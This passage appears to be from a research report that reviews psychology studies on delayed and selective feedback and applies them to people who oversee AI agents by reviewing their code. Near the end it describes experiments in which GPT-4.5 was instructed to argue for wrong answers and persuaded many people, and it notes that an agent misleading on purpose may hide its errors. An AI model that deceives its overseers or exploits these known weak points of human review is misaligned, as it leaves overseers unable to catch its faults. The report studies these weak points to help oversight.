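Both earlier results replicated. With lines, deferring feedback hurt learning of the two-feature rule and the pattern about equally. With dotted rectangles, it hurt learning of the pattern much more, and the small loss on the two-feature rule was not statistically significant. COVIS gives no reason to expect the choice of picture to matter so much, and the difficulty account does not easily explain the results for dotted rectangles, where both tasks involve two features.

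The table also understates the harm, because Edmunds and colleagues left out anyone who scored below 60% at the end. This removed eight of the 24 people learning the pattern with deferred feedback in the first experiment, and 11 of 20 in a later one.

Dunn and colleagues found that the effect also depends on what people see while they wait for feedback. In the first of their four experiments, delay hurt pattern learning much more than rule learning, as in 2003. The difference disappeared when the picture shown during the wait was a fixed one that looked less like the items. It also shrank when people who answered wrongly heard which category was right, not just that they were wrong. If COVIS is correct, the picture shown during the wait should make no difference. The damage may therefore come partly from interference by similar material, and an overseer judges thousands of similar outputs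 before feedback arrives.

Some psychologists doubt that the pattern task measures instinct. Wills, Edmunds and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociable learning processes, associative theory, and testimonial reviews*, cite evidence that people readily report explicit strategies when they do it. So these experiments don't prove that delay specifically harms unconscious learning. But late feedback would harm an overseer's judgment under either theory. It would harm her feel for patterns if COVIS is right, and any judgment that combines several features if the critics are right. She needs such judgments to review code, because the faults that get past automated tests are rarely recognisable from one feature.

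### Learning where to draw the line

A reviewer who knows which features signal risk still has to learn where to set the threshold. She may know that long changes are riskier but not whether to start worrying at 200 lines or 2,000. Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby (2026), in *Is there a Criterion in Criterial Learning?*, tested this kind of learning on its own. They told 59 students which feature of a striped disc mattered, for example that discs with thick bars belonged to category A and discs with thin bars to category B. The students only had to learn the cutoff, in this example the bar width that separated A from B. One group got feedback half a second after answering, and another got it after 3.5 seconds. A third group got quick feedback but had a longer pause before the next item, so that each trial lasted as long as it did with delayed feedback.

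The group with delayed feedback needed more trials to solve each problem, and the longer pause between items did no harm. In a second experiment, 34 other students had to discover which of six features mattered. Each feature had only two values, so there was no threshold to learn, and the delay had no significant effect. On this evidence, people can work out which features matter from delayed feedback but are slower to learn where a threshold lies.

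The result is fragile, however. Crossley and colleagues excluded the poorest performers in the first experiment as outliers, leaving 42 people. When the outliers are included, the difference between the groups disappears. The null result in the second experiment is also weak, because the group with delayed feedback solved somewhat fewer problems, and that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

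Prompt feedback doesn't always make people better at telling things apart. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev ran two experiments on a visual task with 518 adults in total. About half got feedback after every trial and the rest got none. Feedback made people less biased towards one answer (response bias), but it did not improve their ability to tell the stimuli apart (sensitivity) or to tell when their own answers were right. If an organisation speeds up its reports to overseers, they may therefore raise alarms more or less often without catching more faults for the same number of false alarms.

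### How a delay leads to overcorrection

An overseer's decisions have effects that build up before she learns of them. The same is true in experiments on control tasks, but not in category learning, where a person's answer has no effect on the next picture. The best-known control task is the beer distribution game, which John Sterman used in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Four people play a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer, which takes several weeks to arrive. They pay for every case in stock and twice as much for every case they owe.

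Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight every week after that. Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players. Their orders swung from very large to almost nothing, and the teams' costs averaged about ten times what they would have been with a good ordering rule.

A simplified example shows how this happens. A shop wants 12 cases in stock, and deliveries arrive three weeks after it orders them. It has been selling and ordering four cases a week when sales jump to eight. Each week the manager orders what sold that week plus whatever is missing from the shelves, which seems sensible. The table compares this with a rule that also counts the goods already on their way. Under that rule, the manager orders enough to bring stock and goods on order together up to 36 cases, which is 12 for the shelves plus three weeks' sales at eight a week. In the first week of higher sales,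 the shop has eight cases in stock and eight on the way, so the manager would order 20.

| Week | Stock if the manager ignores goods on order | New order | Stock if the manager counts them | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 7 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 9 | 24 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
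| 12 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

In the first week, the manager orders enough to close the gap. For the next three weeks only the old, small orders arrive, so the shelves keep emptying and he orders more to close the same gap again. By the time his stock is back to 12 cases, he has far too much on the way. His stock reaches 32 cases, he stops ordering, and five weeks later he has run out again. If deliveries had taken one week, the same rule would have corrected the stock at once. The manager who counts what is on the way places one large order and then makes no further adjustments.

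When Sterman fitted an ordering rule to his players' decisions, he found that they took account of only about a third of the goods they had on order. Many also came away blaming customers for swings that the players' own ordering had caused. When he asked them afterwards to draw customer demand, they tended to show it rising and falling, although it had changed only once.

A reviewer could overcorrect in the same way. Suppose she learns that a change she approved four months ago had a serious fault, and she becomes stricter. For the next four months, she keeps getting reports about changes she approved before she became stricter. Each looks like a sign that she is still too lenient, so she tightens up again. Checking the approval date on each report and ignoring those from before she became stricter would be the equivalent of counting the goods on order. Her problem is worse than the shopkeeper's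 in one respect. He can see 32 cases in the storeroom, but the sound changes she has wrongly sent back never run, so they leave no such evidence.

In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) had each participant manage an inventory alone. The researchers varied the length of the delay and how strongly each person's decisions affected later sales. As either increased, people fell further short of the results they could have achieved, and they hardly adapted how they made decisions to the harder conditions.

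The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer found something similar with a simulated forest fire. Participants played a fire chief who sent out units and received reports on where they were and what they were doing. When the reports came late, participants were acting on old information about a fire that had since spread, and much more forest burned. They could have compensated by letting the units decide more for themselves, but they did not.

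### How people fill in outcomes they never see

Einhorn and Hogarth's argument about overconfidence depends on what people do with cases whose outcome they never learn. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people store only the outcomes they saw, or fill in each missing outcome with the one they expected and later treat it as if it had happened. The experiment compared people who learned every outcome with people who learned only the outcomes of cases they had accepted. The results were consistent with people filling in missing outcomes.

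This habit can help when a person's expectations are good, because filling in the outcomes of rejected cases gives a fairer picture of all the cases than remembering only the accepted ones. But if the expectations are wrong, nothing corrects them, and the person counts each filled-in outcome as more evidence for them.

Only 40 of the 289 actions the reviewer stopped in a year were faulty. If she remembered all 289 as faulty, she would overrate her catch rate and learn what a fault looks like mostly from actions that had nothing wrong with them. Her suspicions would grow stronger every year whether or not they were right.

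### Misses when targets are rare

People miss more faults when faults are rare, even if every fault is visible. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among other objects in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in bags. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, an increase known as the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep correctly answering "nothing there" gradually stop searching sooner.

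Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, thought that many of these people had seen the tool but hit the usual key out of habit. They ran a similar search with 20 young adults, who each viewed 1,400 pictures, and let half of the participants take back their previous answer. Those who couldn't do so missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures had one, and 31% when 2% did. For those who could, misses rose only from 4% to 10%, an increase too small to be statistically significant with ten people.

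That explanation works for easy searches done at speed. In harder searches that look more like X-ray baggage screening, the miss rate stayed high even when people could correct their answers and had to slow down. The harder searches are the better guide to code review, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a change is unlikely to approve it by accident.

People miss even more targets when a kind of target is very rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted an item 92% of the time if its frequency was above 1%, but only 27% of the time if its frequency was below 0.15%. The underlying study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. So the frequency of each kind of fault matters as well as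 the overall rate. If one change in 250 has a serious fault and the faults are divided equally among four kinds, each kind appears in only 0.1% of changes.

In some experiments, feedback produces the prevalence effect instead of protecting people against it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, studied judgments about coloured dots, some of which were ambiguous. When targets became rare, people who got feedback grew more reluctant to call an ambiguous dot a target. Those who got none grew more willing to, as if their idea of a target had widened to make up for the shortage.

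Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended this to visual search by having people look for a letter T among Ls. Targets were present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 participants who received feedback missed more targets when targets were less common. The 98 who received no feedback showed no reliable change in misses but raised more false alarms. Cox proposes that feedback makes people confident that targets are rare, while people without it suspect that they are missing some.

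This fits the experiment by Fleck and Mitroff, whose participants got no feedback but had read on the screen how common targets would be, and still missed targets more often when they were rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, which extends this research to people who examine blood samples, likewise attributes part of the effect of feedback to what it reveals about the base rate. People can also learn a base rate on their own. In *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making*, Zylberberg, Wolpert and Shadlen (2018) asked people to judge, without feedback, which way a cloud of dots was moving. The participants gradually came to favour the more common direction.

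An AI overseer usually knows from her training or from months of uneventful approvals that faults are rare, so she is more like the participants who missed targets than those who raised false alarms. Her expectation is correct and may even improve her calibration, but it makes her worse at catching the faults that do occur. Some researchers have tried to counter this by retraining people with short bursts of frequent targets.

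### When late correction works as well or better

People can learn without fast feedback. In studies of how people remember facts, a delayed correction often works as well as an immediate one or better, which psychologists call the delay-retention effect. James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik reviewed 53 studies in *Timing of Feedback and Verbal Learning* (1988). Delayed feedback usually did better in experiments where people learned the answers to test questions. Immediate feedback usually did better in studies with real classroom quizzes, and experiments with word lists gave mixed results.

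In a much larger test, *ManyClasses 1* (2021), Fyfe and colleagues randomly varied the timing of feedback on coursework within 38 college classes, with over 2,000 students in total. Overall, students learned about equally well whether they got feedback at once or days later.

Delayed feedback can help, probably because people remember something better when they meet it on two separate occasions than twice in quick succession, and the feedback provides the second occasion. Experiments designed to test this found that delay made people more likely to repeat answers they had already got right, but had little effect on whether they corrected their mistakes. Correcting mistakes matters most for an overseer, so even the favourable evidence is less encouraging than it seems.

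These findings may differ from the ones on category learning because of what the learner can see when the feedback arrives. A student who gets a quiz back usually sees the question next to the right answer, however long the delay. In the category experiments, the picture has gone, and the learner has to connect a tone or a word to a fading memory of it. So the length of the delay may matter less than how clearly people can see or recall the case they decided on. If so, an incident report that shows the original change with the suspicious lines marked should teach a reviewer more than one that only names the change. The experiments by Dunn and colleagues are consistent with this, since more informative feedback reduced the harm from delay.

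The effect of late feedback also depends on the kind of knowledge being learned. A quiz question has one answer, and the student will probably see it again in much the same form. A reviewer never sees the same change twice, so she has to learn something from each one that will help her with the next. Showing her the old case might help her remember it without helping her judge new ones. Late feedback can clearly teach her facts, such as that a certain library leaks memory, and rules, such as "check who can call this function". It is much less certain that it can give her a feel for faults she can't describe.

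### From seconds to months

Skilled intuition outside the laboratory must be able to form without the short-lived trace in the striatum. The neonatal nurses who recognised infections before the blood tests did not get their feedback within 2.5 seconds, yet they still learned patterns that they could not at first describe. So even if a delay of 2.5 seconds is enough to stop pattern learning in an experiment, it does not follow that people cannot learn from feedback that takes 120 days.

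The nurses knew each infant and watched it for hours, so when the result came, they could connect it to what they had seen. The students sorted 600 nearly identical shapes in a single session, and nobody could remember them individually. A code change falls between these cases. It has a purpose and an author, and the reviewer can reread it, but she may have approved another hundred the same day.

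If the dopamine account is correct, cutting the feedback delay from 120 days to one day would not improve learning through dopamine, because both delays are far too long for that mechanism to work. Any benefit would have to come through memory, or from the overseer making fewer decisions before she hears of a mistake.

Trials in experiments on rare targets are also much shorter than most oversight tasks. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, note that a standard search trial lasts about two seconds, whereas a lifeguard watches a pool for hours. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, and they cite a large study in which prevalence did not significantly affect the accuracy of people reading images. The size of the laboratory effect, from 7% to 30%, therefore can't be used to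 predict the size of the effect for a reviewer who takes more time.

The findings from control tasks apply best to AI oversight. In the beer game, weeks of simulated time pass in minutes, so players have little chance to forget what they ordered. They could also write their orders down, and they know that deliveries take time. They still act as if most of what they ordered were not coming. A reviewer whose decisions take four months to show their effects faces the same reasoning problem, and she may also forget what she decided in the meantime.

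## Professions in which outcomes arrive late or never

A laboratory session of an hour or two is too short to show whether long experience makes up for poor feedback. Careers can last forty years, and many professionals who have spent decades in work where outcomes come late or never still lack good judgment. It is difficult to tell how much of this is due to the feedback, because professions with poor feedback also tend to have harder problems. Some people also judge well despite waiting years for results.

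### Where expertise develops

By the early 1990s, decision researchers had generally reported that experts judge poorly, while cognitive scientists had reported that they perform well. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) attributed the disagreement to the kinds of experts each field studied. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and cognitive scientists had looked mainly at people whose subject matter is more stable, such as physicists.

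Shanteau found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors were in both groups because they had expertise in some of their tasks but not others, which is called fractionated expertise. He then looked for features of the work that separated good performance from poor.

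| Good performance | Poor performance |
|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | It changes |
| Decisions concern things | Decisions concern behaviour |
| Experts agree about what they are looking at | They disagree |
| Problems are more predictable | Problems are less predictable |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| The task repeats | Each task is unique |
| Feedback is available | It is unavailable |
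| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| The problem splits into parts | It does not |
| Decision aids are common | They are rare |

Feedback is only one of the features in this table, and they tend to occur together. A grain inspector who grades similar samples all day also has measurements to check them against and a published standard to follow. Some of the features may result from expertise, since people usually build decision aids for problems they already understand. So the table can't show how much feedback alone matters.

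Code review has most of the ten features that Shanteau links to good expert performance. The code stays still while the engineer reads it, she does the same kind of task all day, she can split a change into parts, and she has automated tools to help. The main feature missing is feedback. If the features add up, she should still do fairly well, but if feedback is indispensable, the other nine can't make up for its absence.

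### Weather forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters don't fit the table neatly, because their confidence is unusually accurate even though weather changes all the time. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American forecasting programmes and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Larrick and Feiler report that, in research on confidence generally, people who are 90% sure are typically right only about 70% of the time.

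An experiment at the St. Louis forecast office gives an idea of how much practice weather forecasters get. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, collected forecasts from 14 people between November 1972 and March 1973. On each shift, a forecaster gave probabilities of rain for three twelve-hour periods, the last of which ended within about two days. The busiest forecaster covered 159 periods in under five months. The average forecast was a 22% to 23% chance of rain, so that forecaster would have seen rain in about 36 of them. If one code change in 250 has a serious fault, a reviewer would have to judge 9,000 changes to see 36 faulty ones, and somebody would have to tell her about every fault she missed.

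Forecasters could also start from a calculated figure and check their results against a written record, so their good calibration was not simply a trained instinct. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974), which reports a 1972 survey of 689 forecasters, notes that forecast offices routinely received probabilities calculated by statistical methods. It also cites a 1967 memorandum on using a regional "verification printout" to improve rain forecasts.

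Physicians look much worse. In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009; first published 1981), doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated the chance that their patients had pneumonia. But they were sensitive to how much each symptom mattered and seemed to use the base rate correctly, so they may have been reasonably good at telling which patients were more likely to have pneumonia.

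*Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives figures from a later study that used written scenarios. The table shows the answers from attending physicians, who have finished their training.

| Scenario | Physicians' estimate of disease | Estimate based on research |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia after a positive X-ray | 95% | 46–65% |
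| Pneumonia after a negative X-ray | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer after a positive mammogram | 50% | 3–9% |

Attending physicians' estimates were closer to the research than those of residents, who are still in training, so experience may have helped somewhat. But their estimates were still far from accurate, and even after a negative X-ray they thought pneumonia was as likely as not.

Slow feedback is an obvious explanation, but incentives may matter too. If a doctor misses pneumonia, the patient may die, while treating someone who doesn't have it usually does much less harm. Doctors who lean towards treatment may also come to give high probabilities of pneumonia. Forecasters also feel pressure from their audience. In Murphy and Winkler's survey, about half the forecasters said their rain forecasts were affected by how they thought the public understood them. Some moved their figures towards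 a plain yes or no, and others towards the usual chance of rain for the time of year.

### Prompt results for some patients only

The doctors in *Feedback and the Illusion of Validity in a Medical Clinic* (Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski, 1981) got X-ray results quickly, but they did not X-ray everyone who had pneumonia. They preferred to rely on the signs associated with pneumonia among the patients they X-rayed. Those signs predicted the disease less accurately than the signs associated with it across all cases.

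Selective feedback should produce this pattern. If doctors X-ray mostly patients with a fever, nearly all the pneumonia they find will be in people with a fever. But the doctors' reliance on fever could also have come first. If a textbook taught them to look for fever, they would use it both to order X-rays and to diagnose pneumonia, without having learned anything false from the results. Bushyhead and Christensen-Szalanski conclude only that incomplete feedback "may perpetuate" inefficient ordering.

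Radiologists also learn little about whether their diagnoses were right, and even less about the disease they failed to see. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasts them with anaesthesiologists, who see the effects of what they do almost at once. If the dose is too high, the patient's blood pressure falls while the anaesthesiologist is watching. A radiologist may hear the result when a woman with a suspicious mammogram comes back for more tests. But if a woman has cancer and her mammogram looks clear, another hospital may find it a year later.

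Kahneman infers from this that anaesthesiologists are better placed to develop good intuitions. He bases this on working conditions and doesn't compare measurements of the two groups' skill. *Accuracy of Screening Mammography Interpretation by Characteristics of Radiologists* (2004) does provide good evidence on whether radiologists improve with practice. William Barlow and colleagues matched about 470,000 mammograms, read by 124 American radiologists, with records of which women turned out to have cancer. They found no evidence that radiologists with more experience, or those who read more mammograms a year, performed better overall. Instead, experience and volume seemed to shift the threshold at which radiologists called an image suspicious, which trades missed cancers against false alarms.

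An overseer who has reviewed AI outputs for ten years may likewise have settled into a comfortable rate of objections without getting better at finding faults. But the mammogram study doesn't show that radiologists lack skill. They may differ little by experience because nearly all of them learned the essentials in training, where a senior colleague looked at the same images and corrected them. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar pattern in the annual American football draft, where teams choose among college players. Players whom teams rate more highly tend to have better careers, but no team is consistently better than the others at choosing, because all have invested heavily in scouting. Barlow's study also had no comparison group of radiologists with complete feedback, so it can't show that better feedback would have helped the experienced ones improve.

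### Psychotherapists over time

Another weakness of studies that compare experienced practitioners with newcomers is that the two groups may have differed from the start. Simon Goldberg and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?* (2016) by following the same therapists over time. They studied 170 therapists and 6,591 patients, with an average of nearly five years of data per therapist, and measured how much patients' scores on a distress questionnaire changed during treatment.

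On average, therapists got very slightly worse. The decline was statistically significant and remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and caseloads. Experienced therapists had fewer patients who left treatment early, so they had learned something, perhaps how to keep patients in treatment. The therapists' results were comparable to those in clinical trials, so they were competent, but only a minority improved.

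Slow feedback is only one reason therapists can struggle to develop reliable judgment. A therapist sees the patient every week and notices at once whether a remark has upset them, but has more difficulty finding out whether the therapy is working. Many patients would have improved anyway, some say they feel better out of politeness, and those who leave stop reporting. Larrick and Feiler add that a clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was correct. In early studies they cite, practising clinical psychologists were no better than psychology students at making psychological diagnoses.

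The improvement in early departures fits this account. Therapists can learn from patients who stop coming because that outcome is clear and fairly prompt. Similarly, a reviewer who sees developers' reactions the same day might learn to write comments they accept without argument, but get no better at spotting security holes.

### Political forecasts over months, years and decades

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent nearly two decades testing people who find out very late whether their predictions were right. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living and collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from them. They were overconfident, and their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of well-informed newspaper readers.

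Kahneman and Klein argue that forecasters fail to predict large historical developments because those developments are too complex. They point out that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

Low predictability can explain why the experts did no better than newspaper readers, but not why they were overconfident. Someone who has no idea which countries will have a coup can still be calibrated by using the usual rate of coups as the probability for each country. Larrick and Feiler cite research in which experienced horse bettors were almost perfectly calibrated, although much about a race is unpredictable. Bettors get an unambiguous result within minutes. Tetlock's experts waited years, and those whose forecasts failed could often tell themselves that they had been nearly right or wrong only about the date.

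Tetlock later worked with people who got much better feedback. From 2011 to 2015, the research agency of the American intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament on political and economic questions, most of which closed within a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. The volunteers gave probabilities, revised them as often as they liked, and got a Brier score for each question once the answer was known.

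In its simplest form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who says 99% scores almost zero when right and 0.98 when wrong. Over many questions, forecasters get the best average score by giving the probability they believe, and overconfidence raises their average.

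Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) describes the best 2% of each year's volunteers, who became known as superforecasters. They were well calibrated, and about 70% of them remained superforecasters from one year to the next, far more than expected by chance. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers' forecasts 100 days ahead.

The tournament shows that political events are predictable enough for some people to be calibrated about them over a period of months, but it does not show that feedback turned bad forecasters into good ones. The superforecasters were the top few of a large crowd of volunteers, and they then worked in teams with other top performers. Their questions were also nearer in time and therefore easier. The project's best-known experiments randomly assigned volunteers to training in probability or to teams. Both helped, but the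 experiments did not test what would happen if forecasters never saw their scores.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and his colleagues scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So Kahneman and Klein's claim that long-range political forecasting is impossible is too strong, at least for events that develop slowly and leave signs along the way. The specialists can't have learned their skill from the outcomes of earlier 25-year forecasts, since nobody has a career long enough to make and check more than one or two.

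### Which comparisons isolate feedback

In forecasting, the effect of late feedback is hard to separate from the effect of unpredictability, because any comparison of short and long forecasts mixes the two. Someone who forecasts an election five years away waits five years to learn the result, and the election is also hard to predict because so much can happen first.

Code reviewers differ from political forecasters because the faults they look for already exist when they make their judgment. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year, but it was there to be found on the day the reviewer approved the change. Radiologists are in a similar position, since a patient's tumour is already there when they read the mammogram. The findings on mammograms therefore apply to code review more directly than Tetlock's findings on forecasting do, except when a reviewer has to judge how an agent will behave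 in circumstances that haven't yet arisen.

The ideal way to isolate the effect of feedback would be to follow the same people doing two equally predictable tasks with different feedback. Berwick and Thibodeau (1983) partly met this standard. They asked 56 paediatricians at different stages of training to estimate the chance of a positive result on 392 chest X-rays and 595 throat cultures. The base rates were similar, with about 29% of the X-rays and 33% of the cultures positive. For X-rays, doctors with more training were better calibrated and better at distinguishing patients with positive results from the others. For throat cultures, neither ability improved steadily with training.

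An X-ray can be ready while the child is still in the clinic, but a laboratory usually needs a day or more to grow a culture. The result could be explained by this difference in delay or by the symptoms, and Berwick and Thibodeau's findings don't depend on any measurement of the wait. Doctors can hear pneumonia in the chest, while a bacterial sore throat can look much like a viral one. If a sore throat has no good cues, quicker results wouldn't help. The comparison keeps the profession and the base rate constant, but not the validity of the cues.

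The St. Louis experiment comes closer. The usual forecast gives the chance of rain at a typical point in the area. Winkler and Murphy also asked for the chance of rain somewhere in the area, defined as rain at one or more of 20 gauges. The same forecasters made both forecasts for the same twelve hours. Their usual forecasts were reliable, but their forecasts of rain somewhere in the area were, on average, considerably too low.

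In their normal work, these forecasters learned only whether it had rained at the official gauge. They had years of practice and feedback on the chance of rain at a point, but generally none on the chance of rain anywhere in the city. The idea was familiar, since 36% of the forecasters in the earlier survey preferred to define the chance of rain this way, but preferring that definition didn't necessarily mean they had learned to estimate the probability.

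Some of the error may have come from the arithmetic, since the area forecast was more difficult as well as less practised. If two gauges each have a 30% chance of rain, the chance that at least one gets wet is 30% if they always get wet together and 60% if they never do. A forecaster therefore has to judge how scattered the rain will be, which is much harder with 20 gauges.

The forecasters also estimated what fraction of the gauges would get wet, which wasn't part of the standard forecast either. These estimates were reliable because the expected fraction equals the average chance of rain at a point. If p₁ to p₂₀ are the chances of rain at each gauge, both are (p₁ + … + p₂₀)/20. Feedback on one judgment can therefore help with a closely related one, but here it didn't help with a judgment about the same rain that required a different calculation. Similarly, a reviewer who is well calibrated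 about whether a single change will fail may still badly underestimate the chance that at least one of the week's 500 approved changes will fail.

Experiments on stocking decisions show that selective feedback can distort judgment even when it is prompt and easy to understand. Suppose a manager stocks 50 coats. If customers want 35, she sees that 15 are left and knows she ordered too many. If she sells out, she knows that demand was at least 50 but not whether it was 51 or 90. Larrick and Feiler describe research in which people in this position came to underestimate average demand, even when they knew the basic principles of managing stock and were paid to be accurate. They could see how much they had over-ordered but not how much they had under-ordered, like a reviewer who hears about her visible failures but never about the silent ones.

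These comparisons are stronger evidence that incomplete feedback harms judgment than that delay does. Doctors, forecasters and shopkeepers all made errors where outcomes were missing, even though the results they did see came quickly. Evidence that delay alone causes errors is much harder to find, because in most professions a late outcome is also less likely to reach the person who made the judgment.

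### Learning from outcomes other people saw

Many medical decisions, such as whether to treat high blood pressure in a patient who feels well, have effects that take years to appear. A doctor can make this decision well without waiting for her own patients to have strokes, because earlier researchers followed thousands of patients and recorded what happened to them. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning. Medical students learn what past studies found, then practise on real patients beside an experienced physician, who tells them immediately whether they have assessed the case correctly.

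The student gets quick feedback even though the patient's outcome is slow, because the teacher judges the student's work before the outcome is known. That feedback is only as reliable as the teacher's knowledge. For centuries doctors taught one another to bleed their patients, and every student could have received prompt, consistent feedback on how to do it. The treatment was harmful, but students could not learn that from their teachers, because nobody had properly compared patients who were bled with patients who weren't.

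Insurance analysts, who are on Shanteau's list of real experts, probably also learn from records of past cases. Someone who prices a life insurance policy today may retire before the customer dies. The analyst doesn't need to see that death, because companies have records of many earlier customers, and the risk changes slowly enough for old records to remain useful. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study may have done something similar by learning what countries did in the years before building a bomb.

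Collective learning can also teach intuitive skills if someone first identifies the cues. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers identified the signs neonatal nurses used to spot infections, confirmed them with nurses at a different hospital, and built a programme to teach them to newcomers. New nurses could then look for the right signs before they had seen many sick infants themselves.

An engineer who reviews code can learn what common security holes look like without approving one and waiting a year to discover the mistake, because programmers have been finding and publishing descriptions of them for decades. These descriptions help most with faults that AI agents share with human programmers. No long record exists of the faults peculiar to a new agent, and the supplier may replace the agent before other reviewers have found and described them.

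## Experiments on people judging the output of AI systems

An engineer reviewing a new AI agent has no published record of its faults, so she must learn how much to trust it by using it. Researchers have tested how well people do this, usually by having them take advice from an AI system and controlling what they learn about its accuracy. In the most direct test, people who learned nothing about accuracy placed about as much trust in a system that was always wrong as in one that was always right.

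### Trust with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave people 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each question had two possible answers, and people got only about half of them right. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, some people had an adviser that always argued for the correct answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the person, and the researchers counted how many people it persuaded.

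In the first experiment, people learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser that had been right four times persuaded 95% of people, and the one that had been wrong four times persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, nobody learned the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the person felt unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. The fifth question was one the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also chose at random which students got feedback. The table shows how many of the students who talked with the adviser gave up their correct answer.

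| Feedback after each conversation | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer shown | 67% | 21% |
| None | 38% | 48% |

Four cases with feedback were enough to make most students resist the bad adviser, but without feedback the difference between the two advisers was small enough to be due to chance.

It is less reassuring that 67% of these students let the adviser talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Accurate, immediate feedback had shown them that the adviser had been right every time until then. An overseer whose agent is sound 99.6% of the time is in a similar position. Good feedback would show her that the agent is very reliable, but it could also make her more willing to accept the agent's account of a faulty change.

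People without feedback sometimes noticed that an argument was wrong. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they gave in 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was not. Yet those who had resisted several false arguments trusted the adviser no less on the fifth question. Apparently, noticing its errors didn't lower their trust when nobody confirmed that they had been right to disagree. This result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs further testing. If it holds, a reviewer who sends back a suspicious change and never hears whether it was faulty will judge the agent's next change much as if they had never seen the first.

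People also trusted the AI adviser from the start. In the fourth experiment, some people had another participant as their adviser and others had GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. On the first question where a person and their adviser disagreed, before the adviser had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin by trusting an AI adviser and lose that trust only when they see it make mistakes. If so, an overseer who sees an agent make few mistakes keeps the high trust she started with.

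Feedback was less useful for working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, people with the always-wrong adviser correctly reported that it was often wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to have made honest errors as to have been told to mislead them. The difference matters to an overseer because an agent that makes honest errors won't usually try to hide them.

These experiments compare quick feedback with no feedback. Jones and colleagues expect late feedback to be hard to learn from too, but they did not vary the delay. A single session with five conversations also can't show what people would learn about an adviser over months. In addition, few real systems are wrong every time.

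### What people use in place of outcomes

When people can't see how accurate a system is, they look for other signs of accuracy. Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin studied this in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited* (2021), using a predictive model rather than a conversational one. People relied on the model more if it had agreed with them on cases where they felt confident.

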